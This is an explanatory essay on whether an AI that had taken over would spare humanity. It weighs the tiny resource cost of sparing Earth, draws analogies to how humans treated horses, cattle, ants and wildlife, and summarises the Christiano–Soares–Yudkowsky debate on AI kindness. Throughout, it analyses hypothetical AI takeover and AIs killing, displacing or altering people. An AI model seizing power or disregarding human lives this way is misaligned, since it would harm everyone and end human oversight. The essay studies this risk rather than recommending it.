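Suppose the AI surrounds the Sun with a Dyson swarm but leaves a gap so that the Earth still gets daylight. The Earth catches the share of sunlight that its disc takes up on a sphere at its distance from the Sun. With R for the Earth's radius (6,400 km) and d for its distance from the Sun (150 million km), that share is

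πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about one part in 2.2 billion. Yudkowsky, in MIRI's *The Sun is big*, compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, a businessman worth $170 billion, for $77.

The gap would have to follow the Earth around the Sun. If the AI found it easier to leave a fixed ring open along the whole orbit, it would lose R/d of the sunlight, or about one part in 23,000. The same fraction of Arnault's fortune is about $7 million.

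Both figures assume that the collectors are as far from the Sun as the Earth is. If they were closer to the Sun, the gap would have to be wider, because the Sun is much broader than the Earth. At Mercury's distance, the gap would have to be about 850,000 km across for people to see the whole Sun. But most of the light passing through it would miss the Earth, and other collectors further out could catch that light.

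Even if a swarm let sunlight through to the Earth, its heat would still warm the planet. If the swarm radiated this heat evenly in all directions, the Earth would receive about as much energy from its infrared as it now gets from the Sun. Doubling the incoming energy would warm the planet by more than 50 K. Peters (2025) found in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* that a swarm of solar panels would have to lie beyond the Earth's orbit for life to survive here. Even then, a complete swarm would warm the Earth by 140 K, *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* (Thompson) reports. As a compromise, Peters proposes a partial swarm a little over twice as far from the Sun as the Earth is, which would keep the warming below 3 K. According to pv magazine, it would cover only 22% of the sphere, so the AI would give up 78% of the possible collectors. The same share of Arnault's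 fortune would be about $130 billion, rather than $77.

A superintelligence could probably keep the Earth much cooler, for example by pointing its radiators away from the planet or shading it. But the $77 covers only the light, not the engineering this would require.

Keeping people alive without the rest of the biosphere would take far less energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts. The table compares this with the Sun's output of about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts.

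| What the AI provides | Share of the Sun's output | Same share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Energy for eight billion bodies | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.04 cents |
| Light for their crops, if 1% of it becomes food energy | 2 × 10⁻¹³ | 4 cents |
| A gap that follows the Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | $77 |
| A fixed ring along the Earth's orbit | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | $7 million |

### Delay

Greenblatt and Christiano both think that sparing humans would mainly delay the AI. It would have to slow down or move its industry into space sooner to avoid overheating the Earth. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt guesses that the delay would probably be less than a month, and very likely less than a year. Christiano also thinks a month is more likely than a year, and adds that the delay might be only hours or days if AI progresses as suddenly as MIRI expects.

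Any delay lets the expanding universe carry more galaxies out of the AI's reach. The philosopher Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that the region we could ever affect loses about one part in five billion of its volume each year. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, so the loss is three or four galaxies a year. For a delay of t years, then,

share of the reachable universe lost ≈ t × 2 × 10⁻¹⁰

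An AI that delayed its expansion into space by a month would lose one part in 60 billion of the galaxies it could otherwise reach, and a five-year delay would lose it a billionth. Ord found that the proportions are much the same for spacecraft travelling at 2% to 100% of the speed of light. They depend on the standard view that the universe's expansion will keep accelerating.

On this scale, the Sun's energy hardly matters. Ord estimates that all the stars in the reachable universe have a combined power of about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts, or 10²⁰ times that of the Sun. If an AI left the solar system alone forever without being delayed, it would lose one part in 10²⁰ of that power. With a month's delay, it would lose more than a billion times as much.

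The guess of a month is much less certain than Ord's physics. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) says that almost nobody has worked out how long AIs would need to build things like Dyson swarms. One can roughly estimate the delay from how much smaller the AI's industry would be if it protected the Earth, and how long it would take to catch up. If the AI had to start in space with half as many machines, the delay would be one doubling time, and with a thousandth as many it would be about ten.

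Estimates of the doubling time vary widely. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, used American data on what each industry buys from the others to calculate that a fully automated economy using present methods could double about once a year. Forethought (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, also estimates about a year at first, but thinks doublings could eventually take only days or weeks, as they do in populations of fruit flies and rats.

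| Doubling time | Share lost if one doubling behind | Share lost if ten doublings behind |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 1.6 × 10⁻¹² | 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 1 month | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1 year | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |

Greenblatt's guess that saving the Earth would cost less than a billionth holds in every cell except the last. In that cell, industry grows slowly and protecting the planet delays it a lot, but the cost is still only two billionths.

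### The Earth, shelters or uploads

An AI that cared only slightly about people might choose shelters or uploads, which take fewer resources than the other options. Greenblatt thinks uploads might take about a trillionth of the AI's resources, or even less. By Ord's figures, the AI would lose a trillionth of its resources through a delay of just under two days.

The AI would have to finish the shelters before the planet overheated, but it could run uploads later, when energy was more plentiful.

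Suppose an AI would give up five trillionths of its resources to keep humanity going in some form. It would then accept a delay of up to about nine days. It would not save the Earth if that took a month, but it would build shelters for people if they delayed it by less than nine days. If it saw no important difference between a person and an upload, it would choose uploads instead because they would take fewer resources.

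### Why a low price is not enough

Yudkowsky was replying to people who thought that the Earth would be safe because the solar system is so large. He accepts that sparing it would take few of an AI's resources. Arnault's fortune would easily let him spend $77 on a cookie, but whether he did would depend almost entirely on whether he wanted to. Similarly, an indifferent AI wouldn't leave a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth if doing so took any resources at all. If developers could make an AI want to keep people alive, it wouldn't need a large solar system to do it, since the 800 gigawatts required is only about five millionths of the sunlight that falls on the Earth.

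Readers of *The Sun is big* objected that Arnault has given away roughly $100 million. The essay answers that a rich man's generosity doesn't make any particular gift likely. If Arnault bought things at random for $77 each, he would run out of money before buying three billion of them, and there are many more than three billion things to buy. One reader replied that people would be asking to keep something they already have, not for a random gift. That is a good reason to think a human billionaire would agree, but an AI might not see any difference.

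Christiano had argued the year before that even a tiny preference about humans would outweigh a loss of resources this small. A trillionth of what humanity produces is about $100 a year, and he thinks most societies would spend far more than that on all sorts of goals.

These two points are compatible. Let c be the share of everything it could have that the AI would give up by sparing people, and v the value it places on their survival, measured on the same scale. The AI spares them if v is greater than c. Yudkowsky's argument is about an AI for which v is zero, and Christiano's is that c is so small that almost any positive v would be enough. Suppose half of all misaligned AIs have a v of exactly zero and the other half have a v of at least a millionth. Reducing c from a billionth to a trillionth would then save nobody, because the first half still wouldn't spare people and the second half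 would have spared them anyway. So the dispute is mostly about how likely it is that an AI would care about people at all, or that someone would give it a reason to act as if it did.

However, a preference for keeping people alive can sound substantial and still be too weak to make an AI delay its expansion for long. A reader of Greenblatt's notes imagined an AI that loses one point for every person it kills and gains 1,000 points for every star it uses, and thought it would slow its expansion to keep people alive. Ord estimates that the reachable universe contains between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. If it contains 10²², the AI would lose about 170 billion stars by waiting a month, or 21 for every person alive. By killing everyone, it would lose eight billion points, the value of eight million stars. The AI would therefore give up the whole solar system to save humanity, but it wouldn't delay its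 expansion by much more than two minutes.

Christiano's argument works best for an AI that divides its resources among its aims, as a government divides a budget. Even the smallest share of such vast resources could cover what the AI would lose by delaying a month. To save people, an AI that adds everything up on a single scale, like the one in this example, would have to value each human life more than many stars, unless it found a way to save them without slowing down.

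### Impatience, races and neglect

Greenblatt describes three situations in which an AI might care enough to pay a billionth of its resources and still let people die.

The AI might be impatient. If it values everything 1% less for each year it has to wait, it loses about one part in 1,200 of that value by waiting a month, which is fifty million times as much as it loses from the lost galaxies. Greenblatt thinks a slight preference for keeping humans alive might not be enough to save them if the AI loses much more than one part in a million by waiting a month. It would lose that one part in a million if it discounted the future at just 0.0012% a year, which would be extraordinarily patient for a human investor. If a perfectly patient AI thought that each month of waiting carried a one-in-a-million risk of losing everything, a month's delay would be 60,000 times as bad for it as losing the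 galaxies. Greenblatt points out that most impatient AIs would have less reason to take over, because much of what they valued might be gone by the time they had won. They would also be more willing to accept deals from humans. An AI that has taken over is therefore less likely to be impatient.

An AI would also lose more by sparing humans if it were racing other AIs. Binder notes that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. At that rate, an AI that paused for a month would end up about 6% smaller than an equally matched rival. If they later divided the reachable universe in proportion to their industry, the one that paused would get 48.6% instead of 50%, about 3% less than it would otherwise have had. An AI with no rivals would lose less than a billionth as much from the same delay. If industry doubled every week, the AI that paused would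 get only 5% of the universe. A slight preference for human survival would not justify either loss.

Finally, an AI might want people to survive but never act on it. Greenblatt notes that people and organisations are very bad at acting on small priorities that take few resources and have little to do with their other work. He thinks it plausible but unlikely that an AI would have the same problem, since an AI running a huge industrial expansion might be better at handling small tasks. A billionth of the Sun's output is also about 30,000 times the 12 trillion watts that Ord gives for humanity's present use, so an AI with a finished Dyson swarm could hardly overlook it.

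But the AI would have to act much earlier than that, while its industry was still on Earth. When it used a thousand times as much energy as humanity does now, a billionth of its supply would be 12 million watts, enough to keep only 120,000 people alive at 100 watts each. Saving everyone would take about one part in 15,000 of its energy at that point, and more if it had to grow their food under lamps. An AI that planned over its whole future would consider this a trivial amount. One that gave each of its goals a fixed share of its current energy, with a billionth for humans, would let almost everyone starve before that share was large enough to feed them.

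## What does human treatment of other species show?

An AI that had taken over would have power over people much as people now have power over other animals, so both sides of the debate cite human behaviour as evidence. Optimists point out that people protect whales and keep elderly horses that no longer work, while pessimists point to the many species that humans have wiped out unintentionally. People have treated different animals so differently that what this evidence suggests depends largely on which of them humanity would resemble.

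### Horses

For most of history, people used more horses as technology improved. Matthew Lowenstein, a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, traces this relationship over nearly 6,000 years in a working paper he presented in 2023. People first used horses mainly for war and transport. During the Middle Ages, horses became the main draught animals on farms, and early industry needed even more of them.

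Some people predicted that horses would lose their work long before they did. *Learning more from horse employment history*, a 2025 essay, describes two false alarms. A horse could pull about 50 times as much cargo in a canal boat as in a cart, so some observers expected canals to leave most horses without work. Instead, cheaper transport led people to send far more goods. Later, the railway between Liverpool and Manchester cut the number of daily coaches on that route from 29 to one in about three years. But passengers and freight still had to get to the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

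The internal combustion engine was different because it could eventually replace horses in almost all their work. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), a report for the US Department of Agriculture, lists almost 26 million horses and mules in the United States in 1920 and fewer than 3.4 million in 1958. Slaughterhouses took 6% of the animals that disappeared from farms in 1940. Between 1948 and 1958 they took about 40%, or some 2.7 million, mostly for dog and cat food. Many farmers kept their old horses out of affection and didn't replace them. An AI that was fond of the people it knew could end humanity in the same way, by looking after everyone alive and preventing any more births.

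Lowenstein concludes that people like horses, but not enough to keep giving up huge areas of land to feed animals they no longer need. He expects an AI with its own goals to face the same pressure to use the resources humans live on, even if it has nothing against people.

The comparison is weakest on the share of resources needed. The horses of 1920 took up a large amount of farmland, while an AI might be able to spare humanity by giving up a billionth of the resources it could eventually have. Horse numbers have also recovered somewhat. The American Horse Council's *2023 Economic Impact Study* puts the number at 6.65 million, about twice the 1960 figure, although the two counts may not cover exactly the same animals. Americans own or lease 12.5 million acres for horses, about half a percent of the country's land, and keep the animals mostly for racing, competitions and recreation. But the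 horses of 1920 are a better comparison for the AI's early years, when all its industry would still be on Earth.

Horses have also survived without everyone liking them. Only 1.2% of Maryland households own a horse, but the state has about 94,000 horses, according to the American Horse Council Foundation's *2023 Economic Impact Study of the Maryland Horse Industry* (2024). If many AIs shared power after a takeover, a few that liked having people around might similarly be enough to keep some humans alive, as long as the other AIs let those few keep the necessary land and energy. If a single AI held all the power, there would be no such minority.

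### Cattle

Cattle are still abundant because humans have not yet found anything that serves the same purposes better. They make up 38% of the weight of all the world's mammals, slightly more than humans do, according to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025). Someone might conclude that an AI would also keep a weaker species that was useful to it.

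In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares says that people keep cows partly because they can't yet rearrange the same material into something more useful. If companies learn to grow meat cheaply without animals, cattle numbers could fall as sharply as horse numbers did. *Uncoupling Meat From Animal Slaughter and Its Impacts on Human-Animal Relationships*, a 2020 review, reports that livestock occupies 26% of the world's land and that cultured meat might free up to 99% of the land now used to produce meat. Wildlife could return to that land, or people could spread into it, though the review calls human expansion unlikely because a lack of land doesn't seem to limit the human population. An AI that always wanted more solar panels would be less likely to leave the land alone.

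Being kept as cattle are would not be a good outcome for people, even while they remained useful. There are about 1.5 billion cattle because people eat them and drink their milk, and farmers decide when each one dies. An AI that needed people for a task would have a reason to keep as many as the task required, but no reason to let them live as they liked.

### Ants

People who doubt that an AI would make deals with humans often say that "we don't trade with ants", usually meaning that ants have nothing we want and that we could take it if they did. In *We Don't Trade With Ants*, Katja Grace (2023) of the research group AI Impacts argues that this is the wrong explanation, because ants could do a lot of useful work that we can't force them to do, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, digging tunnels and checking walls for smoke.

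Grace also estimates what it would cost to pay ants to clean. A million ants eat about 2 kg of food a day, which would cost about $3 in sugar. She thinks $5 a day might be enough to tempt them away from foraging, while a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour. If a colony of meat ants takes three weeks to strip a 1.5 kg carcass, it moves about 70 grams a day, which Grace guesses is more than the weight of the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria.

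Her explanation is that people can't tell ants what they want or promise them something in return, and an ant may not have the memory to keep its side of a bargain. Even a deal as simple as a plate of honey in the garden for leaving the house would help both sides, because people wouldn't have to kill the ants. An AI could talk to people, so it wouldn't face this obstacle.

Grace accepts that humans might be worse off than ants in another respect, because ants can do things that people can't, while AIs may eventually be able to do everything that people can. She adds that this needn't happen as soon as AIs become powerful, so people might stay useful in some niches for a while. And someone with no useful skills could still move out of the way when asked, which might be easier for the AI than killing them. That would help people who lived where an AI wanted to build a factory, but there would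 be nowhere to move to if the factories overheated the whole planet.

Ants have also survived human indifference very well. Builders destroy their nests without a thought, but nobody expects ants as a group to die out. However, human industry produces only about a thousandth of the waste heat that would make large parts of the Earth too hot for mammals. Many wild animals may have survived less because humans were kind than because humans have been able to build only so much.

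### Apes and vanished giants

Bostrom compares humanity's position to that of gorillas. Gorillas are much stronger than humans but less clever, so their future now depends more on humans than on themselves. Humans have not wiped out any of the other great apes, but all of them are endangered or critically endangered.

Joe Carlsmith objected that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet have never controlled the fate of mice. This is a good reason to doubt that greater intelligence always brings control. The objection matters less here, because an AI that had taken over would already have control.

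In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Zach Freitas-Groff collected figures on how many species died out when a more capable one appeared. He wanted to base a starting estimate of the danger from AI on past events rather than on arguments about how an AI would think.

| Newcomer | Animals at risk | Share that died out |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | Genera of large animals | 67% |
| Humans | Species of large animals | 50% |
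| Humans | Species of large and medium-sized mammals | 34% |
| An average great ape species, including humans | Species of large animals | 6% |
| An average primate species, including humans | Species of large animals | 0.1% |
| One predatory mammal brought to an island | Bird species | 0.6% |

The 6% is the human figure divided by eight, because there are eight species of great ape and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions that the other seven caused. Dividing by eight makes sense if we don't know whether a new AI will turn out more like humans or more like gorillas. But if we assume that an AI has taken over the world, as humans did and gorillas did not, the first three rows are the better guide, and they are much more worrying.

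Past extinctions don't directly give a probability that humans would die out. Scientists disagree about how much a changing climate contributed to the loss of the large animals. The hunters who killed the last mammoths probably didn't know that no others remained, while a superintelligence would know exactly how many people were left. Freitas-Groff notes that hunting and disease may have little to do with how an AI would cause harm, but he includes these cases because he sees them all as examples of a species spreading without regard for the species around it.

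Extinctions continue today, though people now record them. In July 2026, the International Union for Conservation of Nature confirmed that five marsupials had died out, as Infobae's *Ya son casi 50.000 las especies amenazadas en la Lista Roja* (2026) reports. The organisation's Red List then covered 175,909 species, and more than 49,500 of them were under threat, according to Grupo de Diarios América's *Actualización de la Lista Roja eleva a más de 49.500 las especies* (2026). That is about 28%, but the list covers only a small part of all species and isn't a random sample.

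### Many deaths, fewer extinctions

Counting extinct species leaves out most of what has happened to wild animals. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon et al., 2025) estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as humans and domesticated mammals combined. Wild mammals now weigh 60 million tonnes, according to the Weizmann Institute, where the study's lead author works. Humans and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. The older estimates rely on limited data, but the change is large enough to leave little doubt about its direction.

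The total weight of mammals nearly tripled over this period, because people used fertiliser, fossil fuels and better crops to feed far more humans and livestock. But the total weight of wild mammals fell by more than half. An AI's economy could likewise grow a thousandfold without leaving anything more for people.

*Wildlife Populations Have Plunged Globally, But Some Buck the Trend* (Price, 2026) reports a similar decline among vertebrates. Conservation groups found that the populations they monitor shrank by 73% on average between 1970 and 2022. A small population that collapses can affect this average as much as a large one, so the figure doesn't mean that 73% of all the animals disappeared.

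Marine mammals are the clearest example of mass death with little extinction. Greenspoon and colleagues estimate that their total weight has fallen by about 70% since the 1850s, but only about 2% of their species are known to have died out. If an AI treated people as people have treated marine mammals, billions might die without humanity going extinct.

Some of those species survived because people chose to stop hunting them, but others lived in hard-to-reach places or became too rare to be worth chasing. Neither remoteness nor rarity would protect people on an overheated planet, so the record is a reason to expect survivors only if the AI chose to stop in time.

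### Protection on human terms

People sometimes stop before they wipe out a species. Nitnaware (2026) reports in *Sei whale rebounds, once-extinct-in-the-wild Arabian oryx edges towards recovery* that the number of sei whales has roughly tripled since the 1970s under international protection. There are now more than 1,200 mature Arabian oryx, a desert antelope that had died out in the wild. But people acted late in both cases. Whalers had already killed most of the sei whales, and the oryx survived only because people had kept some in captivity.

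Governments have formally protected about a sixth of the world's land, though they have tended to choose areas farmers wanted least. People spend vastly more on conservation than a trillionth of humanity's yearly output, which is $100. But much of this effort serves human interests. Forests protect water supplies, healthy fish stocks feed people, and tourists pay to see elephants.

Spending on unwanted horses is better evidence of concern for animals that people don't need. According to the American Horse Council, horse rescues and sanctuaries directly add $139 million to the American economy each year, more than a million times that trillionth. An AI that devoted the same share of its resources to people could easily accept a month's delay to its expansion into space, if it had no rivals and wasn't impatient.

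The large sums people spend on saving other species are the best evidence for optimism in how humans treat animals. Species still die out despite this spending because saving them often requires land that someone wants to farm or build on. An AI would give up far less by keeping humans alive, so a much weaker concern might be enough. Christiano takes this human kindness as a reason to think that an AI might care a little about people too.

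However, people protect the animals they like, though they often change them too. Between the 1920s and the late 1980s, while most working horses disappeared, registrations of Thoroughbred foals rose from 2,000 to more than 50,000 a year. The world's dogs together now weigh about as much as all wild land mammals. Wolves have done much less well than the dogs descended from them, which people bred to be friendly, useful or amusing.

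Soares thinks that even people who wanted to preserve nature might alter it deeply, perhaps to end the suffering of wild animals or to suit their own tastes. He expects an AI that cared a little about people to alter them just as freely. Not every such change would be bad, since a gazelle might well prefer a world without lions if it could understand the choice. But people would remove the lions without asking the gazelle, and an AI that thought it knew what was good for people might also change them without asking.

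### How people differ from other animals

Freitas-Groff says his figures might be too high, partly because people have some influence over what AIs want, while mammoths had none over what humans wanted. Even developers who failed to prevent a takeover might have given the AI some concern for people.

AIs learn from an enormous amount of human writing, whereas humans don't learn to think from whales. This could make an AI more sympathetic to people than people are to whales. It would also make the AI better at predicting and manipulating people. But human sympathy for animals probably builds on feelings that evolved for children and companions, which would explain why people find puppies easier to love than beetles. An AI might have no such feelings to extend to another species.

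People are also worse off than farm horses in that an AI might fear they would build a rival to it. Horses could not build anything that threatened a farmer.

Finally, animals can't say what they want or offer terms. The closest cases in which both sides could do so are conquests of one human society by another. In the sixteenth century, the Tlaxcalans of central Mexico fought the Spanish and then allied with them against the Aztecs. The Spanish badly needed their soldiers, and Tlaxcala kept special privileges for centuries under colonial rule, although disease killed much of its population.

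The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, had less to offer. When Māori invaded in 1835, the Moriori could talk to them and decided to offer peace and a share of the islands' resources. The Māori invaders killed about 300 Moriori and enslaved the rest. Only about a hundred Moriori were left by the 1860s, though they have descendants today.

These cases suggest that being able to negotiate helps the weaker side most when the stronger side still needs something from it. Conquerors who needed nothing from the people they defeated could still recognise them as human, live among them and have children with them. An AI would not share human biology, and once its machines could build and repair themselves, it might not need human soldiers or workers.

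## Would it care about humans at least a tiny amount?

A patient AI with no rivals could keep people alive with so few of its resources that almost any real wish to do so would be enough. Christiano and Soares disagree mainly about whether it would have such a wish. They argued about this in 2023, in the comments on a post in which Soares said that AIs would not automatically share the human hope for a universe full of many different kinds of minds. Christiano accepted that, but he thought the post also implied that an AI would care so little about people that it would use them for their atoms, and he found this much less certain.

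Christiano used "kindness" to mean giving some weight to what weaker beings want, just because they exist and want it. Someone who only likes how cows look might be happier with better-looking imitations, but someone who is kind to cows tries to work out what the actual cows want and let them have it. He measured kindness by the share of its resources that an agent would spend on giving weaker beings what they want. Soares thought the word "kindness" had too many other associations, so he called the same thing *pseudokindness*.

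### The only example so far

Christiano thought that humanity would spend much more than a millionth of its resources on protecting what weaker beings want. People kill cows, but only because they get something they value from it. He took Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90% sure that an AI would spend less than a trillionth of its resources this way. That seemed strangely confident to him, since humans, the only highly intelligent species we know of, would spend at least a million times that share.

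A single example can count heavily against a claim that something is extremely rare. Suppose you are 99% sure that only one type of mind in a million is kind at all, and you give a 1% chance that half of them are. Then you learn that humans are kind. This was 500,000 times as likely on the second view as on the first, so the second view is now about 5,000 times as likely as the first. However, this calculation treats humans and AIs as random draws from the same pool of minds, and evolution might often produce kindness even if AI training never does.

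Christiano had other reasons to expect at least a trace of kindness. Human preferences are messy and vary both between people and within each person. If an AI's preferences were just as messy, there would be many chances for a trillionth of them to be kind. Training would also do little to remove such a small amount, because an AI that devoted a trillionth of its effort to others would perform almost exactly as well as one that devoted none.

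A weak preference doesn't always get a share of the budget, though. A reader of Greenblatt's notes on takeover deaths pointed out that someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents will just buy peaches, rather than spend 1% of their fruit money on apples. Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he means a stronger preference than this, one that does get a share. He finds this kind of caring natural because people have it. He said that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy.

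### Is human kindness an accident?

One objection is that Christiano started from a trait humans happen to have and then argued that AIs might share it. Any species might persuade itself in this way that its peculiar traits are common. Humans like art, for example, but that is a poor reason to expect AIs to like it. Christiano agreed about art, since people think to ask about it only because they happen to like it. But he argued that any species, even a cruel one, would want to know whether a powerful AI it was about to build would spare it, so humans didn't choose that question to fit one of their own traits.

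Others say that human kindness is only a side effect of feelings that evolved for children and relatives. Christiano thought that AI training could have a similar side effect, since it rewards AIs for doing things people like and appearing kind. He argued that someone who had never met a human would have no more reason to predict kindness to strangers from a love of babies than from that kind of training. He also rejected the idea that people care about strangers only because genes can't specify precisely whom to care about. People can easily tell relatives from strangers and the weak from the powerful, and they still care a little about all of them.

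Yudkowsky listed about ten circumstances that helped make humans kind. For instance, early humans needed to trade favours but weren't clever enough to keep exact accounts of who owed what, and they understood other people by imagining themselves in the same position. As Christiano understood him, Yudkowsky gave aliens perhaps a 5% chance of being kind and AIs almost no chance, because human kindness depended on so many accidents.

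Christiano drew the opposite conclusion from the length of the list. The circumstances seem to add to one another rather than work only in combination. If any one of them is enough to produce a trace of kindness, and another species has an even chance of each, then only about one species in 1,000 would have none of them. He acknowledged that people would naturally list the circumstances that mattered most for humans, but said it was easy to think of similar ones for AIs. For example, treating people well helps an AI do well in training, it learns to imitate humans who are often kind, and the people it deals with expect it to seem kind.

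Yudkowsky expects such pressures to produce substitutes, just as a taste for energy-rich food led people to ice cream. Christiano answered that similar but weaker pressures gave humans real kindness, even towards creatures that could do nothing for them. He accepted that differences between humans and AIs might reduce the chance of kindness to 50% or somewhat lower, but he called a figure near zero "a joke".

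The exchange persuaded one participant that the chance of aliens being kind was above 5%, but this person still guessed a 90% chance that the first superintelligences would have no kindness at all. The participant argued that a superintelligence could understand kindness without valuing it. That doesn't explain why the chance of any kindness should be as low as 10%, and the participant admitted that the number was mostly made up.

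### Training that continues after the AI is clever

Christiano found one argument against his view compelling. Evolution shaped human feelings while our ancestors weren't clever enough to work out when kindness would benefit them, so a general inclination to be kind was useful. If evolution had kept shaping humans for long enough after they became clever, it might have replaced this inclination with selfish calculation. Developers don't stop training an AI when it becomes clever, so training could remove any kindness the AI picked up earlier.

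Christiano thought this would happen only if kindness put the AI at a disadvantage in training. Suppose an AI learns to negotiate by playing thousands of games against weaker opponents. If it scores more whenever it takes everything they have, training will gradually teach it not to hold back. But if nobody trains it on cases like this, a slight concern for weaker beings will hardly affect its score. He agreed that an AI would eventually stop being kind if its developers trained it long enough on cases where kindness was a serious liability.

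Training might also stop preserving an AI's kindness once the AI was clever enough to please its evaluators without caring about anyone. Later changes to the AI could then, by chance, remove what little kindness it had.

Competition between AIs could have a similar effect even after developers had lost control. Another participant in a later discussion imagined many generations of AIs designing their successors. The AIs best at seizing resources would leave the most copies, and the participant thought tiny amounts of caring were especially likely to disappear. Greenblatt replied that a patient AI that cared slightly about people would see this danger too. It could compete as hard as the others until its position was secure, then spend a trillionth of its resources on people. But even if the AI still cared about people, they might not survive until the competition was over.

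### Caring about the wrong thing

Soares accepted that people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent even a trillionth of its resources on satisfying their preferences in exactly the right way. But he thought there were many ways to care about weaker beings, and most of them would not leave people alive and well.

He doubted that even humans were kind in Christiano's sense. He said he might spend $5 to give all the fish what they wanted, but not if the same $5 could give them what they wanted in a way that eventually raised them to a higher kind of life and taught them the meaning of friendship. He guessed that people who met a young alien civilisation would also rather teach it about friendship than grant its wishes.

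An AI might not spare people even if doing so took only a trillionth of its resources, because there could be something it would rather do with that trillionth. If it cares about people and also about something slightly different from people, it may replace them or change them to suit itself.

Caring about what people want can also go wrong because people want different things at different times. An AI that wanted to satisfy a baby's preferences, for example, would have to decide whether the baby should grow up. An AI might also satisfy the preferences people state, the ones they act on, or the ones they would have after long thought. Soares imagined an AI that devoted a trillionth of its resources to granting wishes, where only the most careful and conscientious people could use theirs without coming to harm.

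Christiano replied that someone trying to help usually asks what the other party wants. He said some utilitarians might "help" another species in a way it considered as bad as murder, but most people would find out that it didn't want this and try something else. He asked Soares to imagine aliens waiting for powerful humans to arrive. One alien hopes the humans will care just enough to leave them a trillionth of the universe, while another is sure the humans will remake alien society in a way as bad as death. Christiano thought the second alien misunderstood how ordinary people help others. Ordinary people try to respect others' independence, and they don't need a complete theory of what is good for someone to know that they shouldn't kill that person.

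Soares said he worried less that people would hate an AI's help than that they would agree to each step and end up somewhere they would never have chosen at the start. Teenagers sometimes hold foolish philosophies, and some would commit to them permanently if they had the power to. An AI that gave people power before they were wise enough to use it could ruin them while doing everything they asked.

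A third participant suggested that an AI worried about getting this wrong could leave people alone. This would avoid the problem of gradual corruption, at least if the AI kept its own projects from making the Earth uninhabitable.

Christiano's reply is a stronger argument that an AI wouldn't kill people than that it wouldn't gradually change humanity. Almost everyone objects to being killed, and an AI that cared at all about what people want would be unlikely to miss this. People's views on how humanity should develop over the next thousand years are much vaguer, so the AI could influence them without going against any clear objection.

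Soares had guessed that people would end up dead rather than altered beyond recognition. By the end of the exchange, he had moved somewhat towards expecting a misaligned AI to keep existing humans and warp them in some direction it preferred. He thought Christiano's argument made this at least 1 in 1,000 likely, and he wasn't sure where his estimate would settle. He conceded more about whether any humans would be left than about whether they would survive, because Greenblatt counts the most extreme alterations as death.

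### Would an AI still care after thinking it over?

Oliver Habryka, who also took part in the 2023 exchange, thought it plausible but unlikely that an AI of roughly human intelligence would care about existing people. He doubted that it would still care after thinking about it further. People once cared about pleasing the spirits they thought made their crops grow, but most stopped when they no longer believed in such spirits. A superintelligence might similarly decide that "existing people" and "what they want" were confused ideas, and that its kindness was really about something else.

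A superintelligent AI might decide that beings who could exist deserve as much consideration as those who already do. It would then have no special reason to keep existing people alive if it could make beings it liked better. Habryka speculated that a language model's ideal human might be something even better than people at producing internet text. He thought it more likely than not that he himself would eventually stop favoring beings just because they were already alive.

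Christiano didn't believe that people would lose 99% of their kindness to existing beings if they had time to reflect. Greenblatt also found it implausible that most humans would, on reflection, want to kill people who wished to go on living. Another participant argued that an AI with even a little kindness would avoid changing itself in any way it expected to lead to something horrifying. Habryka answered that the AI's conclusions would seem horrifying to us but not to the AI.

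If the AI revised all its values at once to fit some abstract principle, there would be a serious danger that it would stop caring about humans. But many people who enjoy philosophy treat the conclusion that they should kill their friends as evidence that the argument for it is wrong. An AI that already cared about particular people could do the same. Its caring would be much less secure if it only vaguely liked human-like things.

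### Partly human values

In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares restated the case in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, distinguishing between an AI that has all human values at a low weight and one that has only some of them. The first might use almost all its resources for its own projects and the rest to give people a good life. The second might lack an essential value, so its interest in humans might not do them any good. For example, an AI with every human value except a liking for novelty might repeat the same "best" day forever.

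They don't expect that future, because developers able to give an AI all the other values could probably add the missing one. They think it more plausible that an AI would develop something like curiosity and a wish to preserve things. Because its other preferences would also affect how it treated people, it might then keep a version of humanity that it had altered to suit them.

They also consider what might happen if an AI devoted a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want". They doubt that an AI would pick up preferences just because the ideas appeared in its training, since they suspect that doing so is a human quirk related to peer pressure. Even if it did, the phrase could mean many things. The table shows their examples, which are illustrations rather than predictions, and whether anyone would probably still be alive in each.

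| What the AI does | What happens | Are humans alive? |
|---|---|---|
| Grants every wish without safeguards | Someone wishes for humanity's destruction | No |
| Separates people and gives each a limited supply of wishes | All but the most careful ruin their minds or lives | Some, at least |
| Gives people a small world that satisfies all their apparent wishes | Spite and cruelty flourish along with love and joy | Yes |
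| Governs forever by the values of the 2020s | People can't act on what they later learn | Yes |
| Lets people change but steers them towards its own tastes | They gradually become something they would have hated | Yes, but altered |
| Counts all life forms almost equally as people | It builds a paradise for nematodes, a very numerous kind of worm | Unclear |
| Puts digital copies of people in a simulation and leaves them alone | The first to master the simulation rule it permanently | Only as software |

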